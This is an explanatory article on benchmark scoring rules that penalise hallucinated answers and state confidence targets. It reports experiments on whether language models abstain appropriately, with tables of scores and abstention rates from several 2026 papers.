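The *Nature* paper includes an experiment on whether stated rules would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. In this method, a model answers the same question twice, then judges whether its two responses agree. If they do, it gives the first response. Otherwise, it abstains.

The table gives average scores per SimpleQA question without and with this method. The penalty is the number of points deducted for an error.

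| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

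The method lowered every model's score under ordinary accuracy scoring, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, it raised every model's score even when the prompt did not mention the penalty, which would give developers a reason to adopt it.

Stating the rule in the prompt also helped on its own, because the models adapted to it. Without the method, stating the rule raised Grok 4's score with a penalty of 1 from 0.02 to 0.22, and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. The gains in the column with no penalty and a stated rule are less relevant to abstention, because the rule there forbade abstaining and the researchers changed the method so that the model chose the better of its two responses.

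All four models abstained more as the target rose, but not enough. At targets of 0.75 and 0.9, their scores without the method were negative, so each would have done better by never answering.

### Whether models respond to the number

A model might abstain more often just because the prompt mentions abstention, without comparing its confidence with the target. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this on 12 checkpoints from four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts stated Kalai and colleagues' rule, and some also told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table shows the share of 500 factual questions on which these models and three others that Moon tested abstained.

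| Model | Rule alone, target 0.5 | Rule alone, target 0.9 | With added line, target 0.5 | With added line, target 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 checkpoints | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 29% | 50% | 50% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

The added line had a large effect, while the target had almost none. The 12 checkpoints already abstained 93% of the time, so they had little room to abstain more, but the other three models could have abstained much more and barely changed. With the rule alone, the checkpoints made inconsistent decisions on 13.5% of questions on average, for example by declining at one target and answering at a higher one. The worst checkpoint was inconsistent on 40%.

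The checkpoints' poor estimates of their own accuracy do not fully explain this. In another test, Moon showed each checkpoint one of its own answers, along with the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give that answer or abstain. The checkpoints averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following it exactly.

Moon concludes that "a high abstention rate is not evidence of compliance". *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) is similarly pessimistic about stated penalties. The models it tested kept answering as the penalty grew, and their average scores became negative on hard benchmarks. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence to avoid the penalty changed almost nothing. The paper attributes this to "a deep behavioral prior that cannot be easily overridden by simple prompt engineering".

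Other results are more encouraging. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured GPT-4o's confidence before offering it the option to abstain, and found that it predicted which questions the model later declined. Training can also help. He and colleagues' RLEC model changed its abstention rate with the target, although it fell short of the highest targets.

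However, what a model learns from such training can be fragile. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to follow targets of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a lower target not used in training. At a target of 0.75, it answered 1% of questions, but more than 90% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt.

A benchmark could ask for a confidence figure instead, but models do not reliably follow that instruction either. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) told fourteen models to report a confidence of 0 whenever they gave no substantive answer. Compliance ranged from 7% to 80% of abstentions, depending on the model. When they did not comply, most models usually wrote 1, possibly to express certainty that they should abstain.

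### Objections and replies

Users may prefer a chatbot that always gives a confident answer, so a developer could do well on a reformed leaderboard and still lose customers. WildBench's grading instructions reflect a similar preference, placing an unhelpful response below one with some hallucinations. Stated targets partly answer this objection because they don't require a model to be cautious all the time. A model that guesses when asked to and abstains when errors are heavily penalised should do well at every target. But a benchmark can't make users value abstention, and a developer whose customers rarely notice false answers would still have a commercial reason to favour guessing.

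Abstaining also has a drawback when someone can check a guess. A programmer who can run a proposed repair against good tests may prefer a doubtful repair to none. If the effort of checking offsets a tenth of the value of a correct answer, and a failed attempt does no other harm, the guess is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above 10%, so the benchmark can state a confidence target of 0.1. Another option is to let a model withhold an answer and record its best guess separately, as *I-CALM* (2026) does. As the prompts added a reward for abstaining and guidance on when to abstain, GPT-5 mini gave more of its low-confidence errors as best guesses instead of answers. A user could still choose to check these guesses.

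No single target suits every use, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge by contrasting an invented expansion of an acronym with a more dangerous error, a false figure for an elevator's capacity. They propose testing several targets, which can be arbitrary as long as the prompt states them. This makes the scoring fair, but it doesn't test whether a model can recognise for itself when an error would be dangerous. People need that skill in ordinary use, since someone who asks about an elevator's capacity will not add that a wrong answer loses nine points. Kalai and colleagues concede that prompts without a stated rule are more realistic, and suggest that benchmarks could score such questions according to how much harm an error would do.

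A model's position on a leaderboard could depend on how the rule is worded. At a target of 0.75, two paraphrases of the same rule led Moon's checkpoints to abstain on 35% and 10% of questions. Using the same wording for every model would make the test consistent, but not necessarily fair to models that respond better to another version.

If a model can't apply a target itself, a developer can apply it to the model's answers. Moon asked each checkpoint whether its answer was correct, converted its response into a probability using labelled examples, and withheld the answer when that probability was below the target. At a target of 0.5, this method answered 46% of questions, with 71% accuracy. It depended heavily on the labelled examples. When they came from TriviaQA and the test questions came from PopQA, another factual benchmark, the result at a target of 0.75 was worse than never answering.

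### Adoption by late 2026

*Nature* published the revised paper in April 2026. It calls questions with a stated scoring rule "open rubric" questions and the ability to adjust to different penalties "controllable abstention." It also restates the rule as giving t points for an abstention and none for an error, which leaves the best policy unchanged but, the authors think, makes the incentive easier to understand.

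Some prominent evaluations now penalise errors. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a "net score" of correct answers minus wrong ones, and AA-Omniscience uses the same calculation. Both fix the penalty at 1, so they don't test whether a model can adapt to other penalties. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the scoring rule in the prompt, which would be a small change for an evaluation that already counts errors.

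Researchers have also added targets to existing benchmarks, as the original proposal recommended. In October 2026, He and colleagues tested their models at ten stated targets on eight benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, both of which the original survey covered. Cost need not be a major obstacle for a large developer, since Kalai and colleagues spent less than $3,000 on their experiment with four frontier models.

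Moon recommends that evaluations with stated rules report how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change consistently with the target, and which questions it chooses to answer. Graders also need to agree on what counts as an abstention. For three of Moon's four model families, nearly all the abstentions under the rule alone were replies that did not open with an explicit refusal but that a language model judged to contain no real answer. A simpler grader that looked for a refusal in the first sentence missed almost all of them.
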